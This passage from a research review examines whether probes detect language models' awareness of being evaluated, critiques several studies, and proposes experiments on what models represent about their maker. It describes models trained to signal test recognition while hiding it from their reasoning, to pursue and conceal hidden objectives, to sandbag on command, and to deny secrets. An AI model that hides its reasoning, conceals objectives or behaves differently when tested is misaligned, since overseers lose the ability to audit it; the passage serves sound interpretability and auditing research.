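The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the researchers chose its layer (out of 80) and its decision threshold on the same prompts they used for scoring. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With 400 prompts, half of each kind, the best of 80 uninformative layers would reach about 0.57 from sampling noise alone. A more serious concern is that a probe built from a dataset called "Truthful Statements" reached 0.795, so the main probe's performance may not have depended on the questions about being tested.

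The direction is also one that CCS would never see. In the notation used earlier, w is the effect of the answer word, t the effect of a text being true, and ȳ the average truth value of the propositions. Then

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2(w + ȳ t)

The main probe is this difference, which CCS subtracts from the data before fitting. For truth to vary in the data CCS uses, the same pairs would need to follow many different conversations.

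Some of the study's other results suggest that the probe responds to layout. The prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and it classified maths questions from real users as test-like. It did the same for every prompt in a set about insider trading and 94% of those in a set about deliberate underperformance, but only 37% in a set of short, realistic stories about lying. The study interprets this as evidence that safety tests look artificial to models. That may well be right, but a probe that detects artificial-looking text would give the same result even if the network infers nothing from the artificiality.

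The researchers also tried to use their probes to change the model's behaviour. They told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probes' directions to the activations recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. If the directions represented "I am being tested", one might have expected them to recover more. But the model was underperforming because it was told to, not because it had detected a test, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against that interpretation.

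In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same first-person pairs to models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They report that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. They measure it by how far the AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer, so a probe that gets the order backwards, ranking nearly every real request above every test, also scores high. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which gives them more chances to score high on this measure.

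The choice of models weakens the result further. Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models but name only ten outside the Qwen family. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because their scores did not rise with size and peaked at unusual layers, and they suspect that Qwen's training data included benchmark data. Yet they kept Gemma-3-27B, which peaked at layer 3, even though a Qwen model of similar size peaked at layer 2. A difference between kinds of text that is clear by layer 3 probably reflects words and punctuation more than any conclusion about the situation. For GPT-OSS-20B, switching from the default chat template to either of two others substantially lowered its peak score.

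### Crossing layout and purpose

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates the two explanations by varying layout and purpose independently. The benchmark-style tests come from three standard benchmarks, and the ordinary requests come from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats. A language model rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to produce real requests that look like tests. The tests that look like chat are the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. The benchmark questions and the ShareGPT requests are matched in length.

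Researchers usually train a probe to tell benchmark tests from ordinary chats. The study compares such a probe with one trained on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training data | Test, benchmark layout | Test, chat layout | Real request, benchmark layout | Real request, chat layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
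| Two groups, the usual way | 98.8 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

The usual probe evidently responds to layout. It misclassified nearly all the rewritten requests and missed every test in chat form, and the results were almost the same at every layer reported. Tone made no difference, since the probe still classified requests rewritten in formal academic prose as deployment. It also failed to detect safety tests, classifying all 920 prompts from two collections of harmful requests as deployment.

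The perfect score on tests in chat form casts doubt on the study's conclusion, drawn from the second row, that a probe can learn the purpose once layout no longer gives it away. The opening line of a dialogue contains no question and no sign of grading, so a person who read it would have no reason to suspect a test. A probe that identifies every one as a test has more likely learned what MuTual dialogues look like, which it could do because the training and test items came from the same four collections. Crossing layout and purpose is the right design, but each combination needs several sources, with at least one left out of training.

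### Represented and voiced awareness

Heidari and colleagues derived a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts that contrast a real user with an AI evaluator. This direction should depend less on layout. It reached an AUROC above 0.7 in tests on 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 real chats, repeated with ten samples. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

The comparison with random directions shows that the result depends on the particular direction, but not that the direction represents being tested. It could instead represent other differences between the prompts, since the honesty benchmark puts models under pressure to lie, often in an assigned role, and few real chats do. The direction already separated the two kinds of prompt in the base Olmo 3 models, which have no trained Assistant to be the subject of a test, so it seems more natural to attribute the separation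 to a difference between kinds of text. Fine-tuning improved the separation and changed the direction somewhat (its cosine similarity with the original was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model). Later training barely changed the direction.

The probe's direction could also reverse on a new benchmark. In Nemotron-49B, the probe at the last token worked only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, the middle layers gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on the honesty benchmark, so the probe, whose threshold and sign were chosen on maths and trivia questions, tended to rank the prompts in the wrong order. An investigator who fixes the sign of a label-free probe on one kind of test could therefore mistake another kind for real use.

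Measuring what models say about being tested is also difficult. The finding that at least 93.9% of outputs showed no awareness depends on a judge with strict instructions. When Heidari and colleagues used the same judge model with a looser 0-to-100 scale, it rated 57% to 67% of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo models as showing some awareness, compared with 3% to 6% before fine-tuning. They read 80 outputs that the loose judge scored high and the strict judge scored zero, and only four mentioned an evaluation. Most of the others reasoned about an assigned role or the instructions. The strict figures are probably closer to the truth, but changing the judge could make the reported gap between represented and voiced awareness large or small.

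Adding the direction to the activations made outputs mention a test more often, although the probe's scores hardly predicted which outputs would do so. On the judge's scale from 0 to 3, the average rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, but only by about 0.2 in the larger Olmo model. The direction therefore has some influence on what models write, but it may represent only the topic of evaluation. A model whose activations are shifted towards "AI evaluator" may write about evaluators without concluding that one is present.

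A direct comparison of asked and voiced awareness comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models, which Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite:

| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned being tested unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

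The newer model was better at recognising tests and mentioned them much less. But asking the models afterwards doesn't establish what either one represented during the conversation.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues used a model organism to create the labels that the other studies lack, which record whether the network took each prompt for a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep adding the sign but to stop discussing tests in its written reasoning.

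The sign mostly worked as intended. The table shows how often it appeared on three sets of prompts. The system prompt identified the model as a member of the invented family and, in the last three columns, also described the situation.

| Prompts | No description (%) | "Evaluation" (%) | "Deployment" (%) | "Not an evaluation" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
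| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

When the prompt did not describe the situation, the sign followed layout. It appeared on almost every exam question but seldom on harmful requests, although both sets are tests. Training may have encouraged this, since Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark prompts where the sign appeared and real chats where it did not, then reinforced both patterns. But a description of the situation could override layout completely. The sign therefore seems to depend on something like the proposition that the conversation is a test, with layout as the main evidence when there is no description. It failed on tasks where the model acts as an agent with tools, appearing at most about 6% of the time even when the system prompt announced an evaluation.

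Donnelly and colleagues then fitted ten probes on the original Qwen model, before the extra training, and used them to predict where the sign would appear. Four were contrastive directions, including one from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The other six were trained on examples of the original model's reasoning, which a judge had labelled by whether they mentioned a test. The table compares the 16-pair direction with the best of the trained probes, both applied to the activations just before the model starts to reason.

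| Prompts | 16-pair direction (AUROC) | Best trained probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| Reasoning tasks (BBH) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

The four contrastive directions had medians from 0.45 to 0.56. The one high score for the 16 pairs is misleading, because all the reasoning tasks begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Two other, more elaborate methods did about as well as the best trained probe. A method that translates activations into likely words had a median of 0.717, and a model trained to answer questions about activations had a median of 0.632.

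The same pairs gave an AUROC above 0.7 at separating tests from chats but were at chance at detecting what the network represents as a test. This is the strongest evidence so far that the two tasks are different. Part of the drop may have another cause, since the models differ and training the organism may have moved the relevant direction. However, the 16-pair direction still affected the organism's behavior. Adding it to the activations raised the rate of the sign on harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. A direction can influence a decision and still be a poor measure of it, because the score also picks up every other feature that overlaps with the direction.

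### Where each study uses labels

| Study | Labels that fit the direction | Labels that score it |
|---|---|---|
| *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* | Whether "Yes" or "No" means a test | Whether a prompt is typical of testing or deployment |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | The same | The same |
| *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* | The collection a prompt comes from | The collection a prompt comes from |
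| Heidari and colleagues | Whether a short prompt mentions a user or an evaluator | The collection a prompt comes from |
| Donnelly and colleagues, trained probes | A judge's view of whether the reasoning mentions a test | Whether the organism writes the sign |

Like Anthropic's probe built from a single question, the contrastive directions need almost no labels. But using them assumes that the average difference between the halves of the pairs is the feature of interest, whereas CCS searches for a feature that varies from pair to pair. Only the last row uses labels for something close to what the network itself represents.

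### A label-free version

A label-free experiment can use the design with one proposition and many contexts. Each conversation ends with the question "Is the following statement true or false?" and the statement "This conversation is an evaluation of the AI system taking part in it." The network processes each conversation twice, once with the answer "True" and once with "False".

If the investigator also wants a negated version, it should say that the conversation is *not* an evaluation, rather than that the AI system is in deployment. CCS needs statements that cannot both be true, and developers do test deployed models, so a conversation can be both an evaluation and part of a deployment. In the organism, the description "deployment" barely reduced how often the sign appeared on exam questions, while "not an evaluation" removed it.

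Asking about evaluation may also create the evaluation awareness it is meant to measure, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* points out about direct questioning. Here the question follows every conversation, so it cannot make one look more like a test than another. But if it leads the network to represent all of them as tests, the truth value will be the same for every conversation, and subtracting the averages will remove it. Limiting the statement to "the conversation before this question" should help.

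Layout is the main rival, and crossing it with purpose allows the investigator to remove it. Let yᵢ be 1 if the network represents conversation i as a test and −1 if not, and let fᵢ be 1 for a benchmark layout and −1 for a chat layout. Suppose that layout changes the effect of the answer word by a vector u. After CCS subtracts the averages, half the difference between the "True" and "False" vectors is

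(yᵢ − ȳ) t + (fᵢ − f̄) u

In ordinary data, yᵢ and fᵢ are nearly always equal, so this is close to (yᵢ − ȳ)(t + u), and no method that uses only these differences can separate t from u. If the data include both tests and real use in each layout, subtracting each layout's average removes the second term, much as separate averages for affirmative and negated statements remove the effect of wording. The first term remains as long as the network represents some conversations in each layout as tests and others as real use.

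### An example with 200 conversations

Suppose the investigator has fitted a probe on general facts in the same template, or on several thousand other conversations, and keeps 200 for testing it. There are 50 of each kind:

- benchmark layout, test: exam questions with instructions about scoring
- benchmark layout, real use: teachers correcting quizzes and students checking homework
- chat layout, test: scenarios that evaluators have staged, with some implausible details
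- chat layout, real use: ordinary requests from users

The investigator knows which conversations are tests but uses this only to score the probe, and uses general facts to determine which end of the direction means "true". In a separate run, the investigator asks the Assistant whether each conversation is a test. Suppose the Assistant answers "Yes" for 30, 20, 10 and 0 conversations of the four kinds, respectively. The table shows how many conversations of each kind the probe would classify as tests if it followed each feature perfectly.

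| The probe follows | Benchmark, test | Benchmark, real use | Chat, test | Chat, real use | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The Assistant's answer | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| The proposition, if the network is right every time | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 200 |

A layout probe is at chance on this set, however well it would do on ordinary data.

To check whether a probe is only tracking the Assistant's answer, the investigator looks at the 80 conversations where that answer is wrong. The Assistant missed 20 tests in benchmark layout and 40 staged scenarios, and it mistook 20 real requests for tests. A probe that tracks the Assistant's answer gets all 80 wrong, and one that tracks layout gets 20 right. A probe that gets most of the 80 right is tracking something other than the Assistant's answer or the layout.

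Real results will be messier. Suppose the probe's average probability is 0.85 for tests in a benchmark layout, 0.70 for non-tests in that layout, 0.45 for tests in the other layout and 0.10 for non-tests in the other layout. Being a test raises the probability by 0.15 in the benchmark layout and 0.35 in the other, an average of 0.25. A benchmark layout raises it by 0.40 for tests and 0.60 for non-tests, an average of 0.50. Layout has twice the effect of purpose, but this doesn't show that the probe is detecting layout, because the network may be using layout as evidence that the conversation is a test, as a sensible reader would.

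The investigator can distinguish these cases by adding a sentence to the operator's instructions that states whether the conversation is an evaluation, then running all 200 again with each version. The effect of layout should stay near 0.50 if the probe detects layout, but shrink if the probe tracks the proposition, because layout is no longer needed as evidence. The organism's sign showed this kind of shrinkage. The gap between exam questions and harmful requests was about 95 percentage points without a description, 6 points when the system prompt said "evaluation", and almost zero when it said "not an evaluation".

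The probe could also respond to the word "evaluation" appearing in both the instructions and the statement. As a control, the investigator can add a sentence saying that yesterday's conversation was an evaluation. This repeats the word but gives little reason to think the present conversation is one, so the probe's reading should hardly change unless it is responding to the word.

The added sentence will probably change the Assistant's answer too, unless it was trained to reply that it cannot tell. That stock reply is less of a problem here than for questions about who made the model, because it is the same in all 200 conversations and so can't explain why the probe scores some higher than others. The investigator can give the model a chance to take a shortcut in each conversation and compare its behaviour across conversations with the same layout. If the model takes fewer shortcuts where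 the probe's score is high, even though the Assistant always replies that it cannot tell, the score probably reflects information about the test that the Assistant does not state.

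## Who made the model, how it was trained and where it is used

Unlike a suspicion of being tested, a model's maker, training and deployment are usually matters of record. Laine and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about such facts for the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has seven categories of task. Some SAD questions depend on which model is answering, and others are the same for every model. *From Imitation to Introspection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second kind. The model is given the goal of getting more humans to cultivate virtue, and must choose between being virtuous itself and telling everyone who talks to it about the importance of virtue. A person could sensibly choose to be virtuous, but telling people suits a chatbot better because it isn't human and talks to a great many humans.

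### Models that name the wrong developer

Many models wrongly answer the easier question of who made them. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models and found that seven were confused about their identity. They also collected earlier cases, including Google's Bard, which said in Chinese that Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had.

Newer models make the same mistake. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named different companies depending on how they were questioned. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI". *STEMMA* (2026), an adversarial test of whether models keep to their identity, found that most wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

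Li and colleagues found that the confused models' outputs differed from those of the models they claimed to be, and concluded that the confused models were hallucinating. The difference is good evidence that they were not relabelled copies, but they could still have learned from text that another company's chatbot wrote. The Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation when its model Spark sent a user to an OpenAI link, saying that widely used training data contained such links.

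Suppose Company A made a model that says OpenAI made it. The table shows what a perfect truth probe would find under three explanations.

| Why the model says "OpenAI" | What the network represents | Probe's score for "OpenAI made you" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: nothing in training identified the maker, so the model names a likely company | Chatbots often come from OpenAI | Middling |
| Imitation: the training text included ChatGPT's descriptions of itself | OpenAI is the maker | High |
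| A trained line: the developer taught this answer, but other training identified Company A | Company A is the maker | Low |

A developer would rarely train its model to say a competitor made it, but a company that resells a model may well train it to say the reseller made it.

A real probe might have found the Assistant's stated view, or just an association between OpenAI and chatbots. It would then give a high score in all three cases, so a high score doesn't show why the model gives the wrong answer. A low score is more interesting because it contradicts the Assistant's answer, though a badly placed threshold could also produce one. Varying the question helps a little, because an answer the model was trained to give should be fairly stable. A model that names different developers when the question changes is more likely to be guessing or imitating.

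### Probes for facts about the model

Chen and colleagues came close to probing for such facts. They used 1,000 two-choice questions from SAD as one of ten datasets on what they call self-consciousness, which they define by how a model processes information. They ran the questions with correct and incorrect answers through four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used labels to train a linear classifier on each attention head, a unit within a layer that moves information between tokens. They trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest.

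The activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct carry some information about which answer is right. Correct and incorrect answers were easiest to tell apart in layers 10 to 16 and harder in later layers. The paper plots the accuracy of individual heads on a scale from 50% (chance) to 80%. But Chen and colleagues used only the parts of SAD that are the same for every model, so none of the questions could be about who made the model. A model could answer many of them from general knowledge about chatbots.

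Kaiser and Enderby's training data includes questions about "you" that have known answers, such as whether you can process variable sequence lengths. These questions also concern language models in general.

No published study seems to have used CCS or another label-free truth probe to test what a model represents about its maker, training or deployment. Recent work on CCS, such as *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, still deals with statements about the world.

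### Planting a fact and training the model to deny it

Nobody can look up what an ordinary network represents about its maker, so the most informative experiment would create the representation first. A researcher would teach the network that Company A made it, train the Assistant to say that Company B did, and check which company a label-free probe identifies as the maker. Both companies should be invented, so that the network has no earlier evidence about either.

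Four copies of the model are enough for a simple version. The researcher fits the probe on general facts, which also settle its sign, and calculates for each copy

D = p("Company A made you") − p("Company B made you")

The numbers below are invented.

| Planted documents name | Assistant's trained answer | D |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Company A | 0.8 |
| Company A | Company B | 0.3 |
| Company B | Company A | −0.2 |
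| Company B | Company B | −0.7 |

If the documents and the trained answer have separate effects that add up, the effect of the documents is

(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.5

and the effect of the trained answer is

(0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.25

The probe follows the documents twice as strongly as it follows the Assistant. The average of the four values, 0.05, reflects a slight preference for the name "Company A" that is unrelated to training. A probe that tracked only the Assistant's stated view would show no effect of the documents.

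Training the model to deny the planted fact might also erase it, in which case a probe that favours the trained answer would be right. The researcher therefore needs separate evidence that the fact survives. Persona fine-tuning barely moved the truth probe in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, so light training in denial may leave the fact in place. Tasks that depend on the maker provide a better check. If the documents say that Company A is based in Lisbon, the researcher can ask the model to draft a letter to its developer and check whether it addresses the letter to Lisbon.

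### How deeply planted facts take hold

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic document fine-tuning, a way to plant facts in a language model. To plant a fact, they started with a detailed description of a world in which it is true, then had a language model write and revise articles, textbooks and other documents set in that world. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. In their main tests they planted 24 false facts, usually one per model, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

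A planted fact should affect more than the answer to a direct question. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F), then asked it to write code for a smart oven. They also told models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. The models mostly kept the facts planted through documents when challenged this way, except for some of the most absurd ones. Facts supplied in a prompt also affected the models' work, but the models often gave them up when challenged.

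The same study used labelled probes trained on general knowledge. It counted a fact as planted if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most facts from documents met this criterion, again except for the most absurd, but so did most facts from prompts. A high score for "You run on a bank's website" may therefore reflect only the operator's instructions. An investigator could test this by challenging the claim.

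In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and looked for any direction that separated the false ones from the truth. They found one for most of the false facts, but for none of the events set after the model's training data ended and for only two of the five plausible events set earlier.

If a network has never learned who made it, a planted fact about its maker would probably resemble these plausible facts. A finished chat model is a harder case because its developer has already taught it who made it. The test also shows that one model can learn 40 planted facts at once. A researcher could therefore plant dozens of facts about a model's training and deployment, which would help with the shortage of propositions about the model itself.

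### Models that keep a secret

Researchers have also trained models to hide what they have learned. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built on this work with 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country.

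These models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play PRISM-4, a fictitious model from an invented company, Nexus Research. Half learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents about evaluations of PRISM-4, and half from example chats. Many then confessed to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues collected the confessions, had another model rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the behaviour, and trained the models to prefer or imitate the rewritten replies.

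They then gave an AI investigator various tools for finding the hidden behaviours. For models that had learned from documents and then imitated the rewritten replies, tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The rate rose to 86.6% when a second model wrote many different openings and these models continued them as plain text, without the chat format. Much of the secrecy therefore seems specific to the Assistant role, although this technique helped much less with models that had learned from example chats.

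None of the hidden behaviours involves giving a false answer about who made the model, but PRISM-4 would suit an experiment on this. Its instructions already identify Nexus Research as its maker, although Meta did most of the training that produced its weights. A researcher would have to specify in advance whether "you" in the questions refers to the character or the network.

Cywiński and Ryd led two studies of models with secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) adds a model that has learned the user's gender, a fact about where the model is used, but denies knowing it. Both studies read the activations with the logit lens, which turns them into likely next words, and with sparse autoencoders. Neither method needs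 labels for the secret, but in the second study the small model that interpreted the results was given the type of secret to look for.

These readings usually helped on ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret, but helped less on direct demands for it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without accessing the secret, so the secret is in the activations only some of the time.

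CCS would face the same difficulty with "Company A made you". If the question triggers a stock denial, the planted fact may not appear in the activations at that moment, in which case the probe can find only the denial. Putting the proposition after a task that needs the fact, such as the letter to the developer, may help.

Where the proposition appears in the conversation could also matter, because training a model to deny who made it changes what the Assistant says in its own turn. Slocum and colleagues put their statements in the assistant's turn, while the role-playing study put them in the user's turn and found that the choice made little difference for historical facts. It would be worth trying both positions with a model trained this way.

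### Where planted facts can mislead

Planted facts may be easier to find than natural ones. In an earlier draft of the second study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret word. This biased the activations towards the secret and made activation-based methods look unrealistically good at finding it. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. But each secret still comes from a single round of fine-tuning, while a developer's training has many stages and may spread the information more widely through the network.

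Planting can also disturb what the network represents about other things. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call one such effect reality drift. After training on documents about invented entities, models also start to treat unrelated fictional entities as real. Qwen3-14B assigned Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before this training and 55% afterwards.

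They also trained labelled truth probes and measured how much higher real entities scored than made-up ones. The gap fell from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points, mostly because the average score for real entities dropped from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. This could distort a comparison between an invented maker and a real one, since "Nexus Research made you" might come to score higher than "Meta made you" partly because scores for real entities had fallen in general. The design above uses two invented companies, with documents for each given to different copies of the model, so most of this drift should cancel out.

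Nutter and colleagues reduce the damage by grafting, which means training the model on the documents before it has learned to be an assistant, then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished chat model. This kept a gap of 18.6 points on the same model. Grafting also suits the present purpose, because a network may be trained on text about its maker before it is trained to act as the Assistant. The documents would then describe "Model M", and the instructions would have to identify the finished model as Model M.

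A model may also fail to learn a planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. If a probe finds no trace of a planted fact, the researcher should first check whether the model learned it.

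### Four conditions for a belief

Even a successful probe might have found a trace of the documents that does not affect what the model does. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose the four conditions for a belief that Kaiser and Enderby adopted: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single one is enough.

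The probe should be accurate about things the network can be expected to know. One correct score for "Company A made you" proves little, so the investigator needs to test a range of facts, such as whether the model can process images. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the probe tracks truth, because other properties, including what the Assistant would say, can coincide with truth on the test set.

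A probe's scores should be coherent, which means they should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. "Company A made you" and "You are a product of Company A" should score alike, and "Company A did not make you" should score the opposite way. The probe should also score compound statements, such as "Company A made you and Paris is in France," consistently with their parts. An investigator can test this without knowing who made the model, but a claim the Assistant was well trained to repeat would also pass.

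**Uniformity.** The same probe should work across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction whose sign flips between topics as a different way of decoding, so a probe fitted on cities has to keep its sign on questions about the model's maker. They see this condition as partly practical, since a representation that needs a new method for every topic would be of little use to an investigator.

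To meet the use condition, the network should rely on the representation to produce its output. Kaiser and Enderby think their approach meets this condition, partly because their logistic probe stayed stable when the model was told to say "Yes" or "No". But only an intervention can show that a representation influences the output.

### Testing use by steering

Suppose the documents name Company A and the Assistant has learned to say "Company B". The researcher gives the model a task that depends on its maker, such as the letter to the developer. The prompt includes the statements "Company A made you" and "Company B made you" and says that only one is true. At the last token of each statement, the researcher shifts the activations a along the probe's direction θ, scaled to length one:

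a′ = a − αθ for Company A

a′ = a + αθ for Company B

If the network uses this direction to represent what is true, the letter should go to Company B instead of Company A. The answer to "Who made you?" may not change, since it was already "Company B". If both shifts are then reversed and the Assistant still answers "Company B" while the letter goes to Company A, the direction affects the task but not the trained answer.

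The shift must be small, because when Chen and colleagues steered models along directions for some of their other concepts, strong shifts often damaged performance badly. A confused letter would therefore mean little, and the researcher should look for a clean switch from one company to the other. Neither random shifts of the same size nor shifting two statements about cities should produce that switch.

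A clean switch still would not prove that θ is the direction the network itself uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different vectors can have the same effect, and tests this on two models with traits that include truthfulness. For a small shift v, the change in the output is roughly Jv, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to the activations. If n is a direction with Jn = 0, then

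J(v + n) = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect on the output, although probes built from them could give different scores. Steering can show that a direction influences what the model does, and the other three conditions are still needed to show that its score tracks a belief about the maker.

### What each pattern of results supports

The table assumes the experiment with two invented companies, where the documents name Company A and the Assistant says "Company B".

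| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe favours Company A in every wording, its preference reverses when the documents name Company B, and steering changes where the letter goes | The network's knowledge |
| The probe favours Company B, while tasks that depend on the maker still follow the documents | The persona's view |
| The probe favours Company B, and those tasks follow Company B as well | The persona's view or the network's knowledge, since the training in denial may have replaced the planted fact |
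| The probe favours Company A whether or not the statement contains "not" | A surface feature, such as an association between the company and chatbots |
| An invented company that appears in no document scores as high as Company A | A surface feature or reality drift |
| The probe favours Company A in every wording, but steering has no effect on the letter | Information about the documents is present, with no evidence that the network uses it |
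| The answer changes with the random starting point, or random directions do equally well | Nothing |
| Both companies score near 0.5, and the model never uses the planted fact in any task | Nothing, because the planting probably failed |
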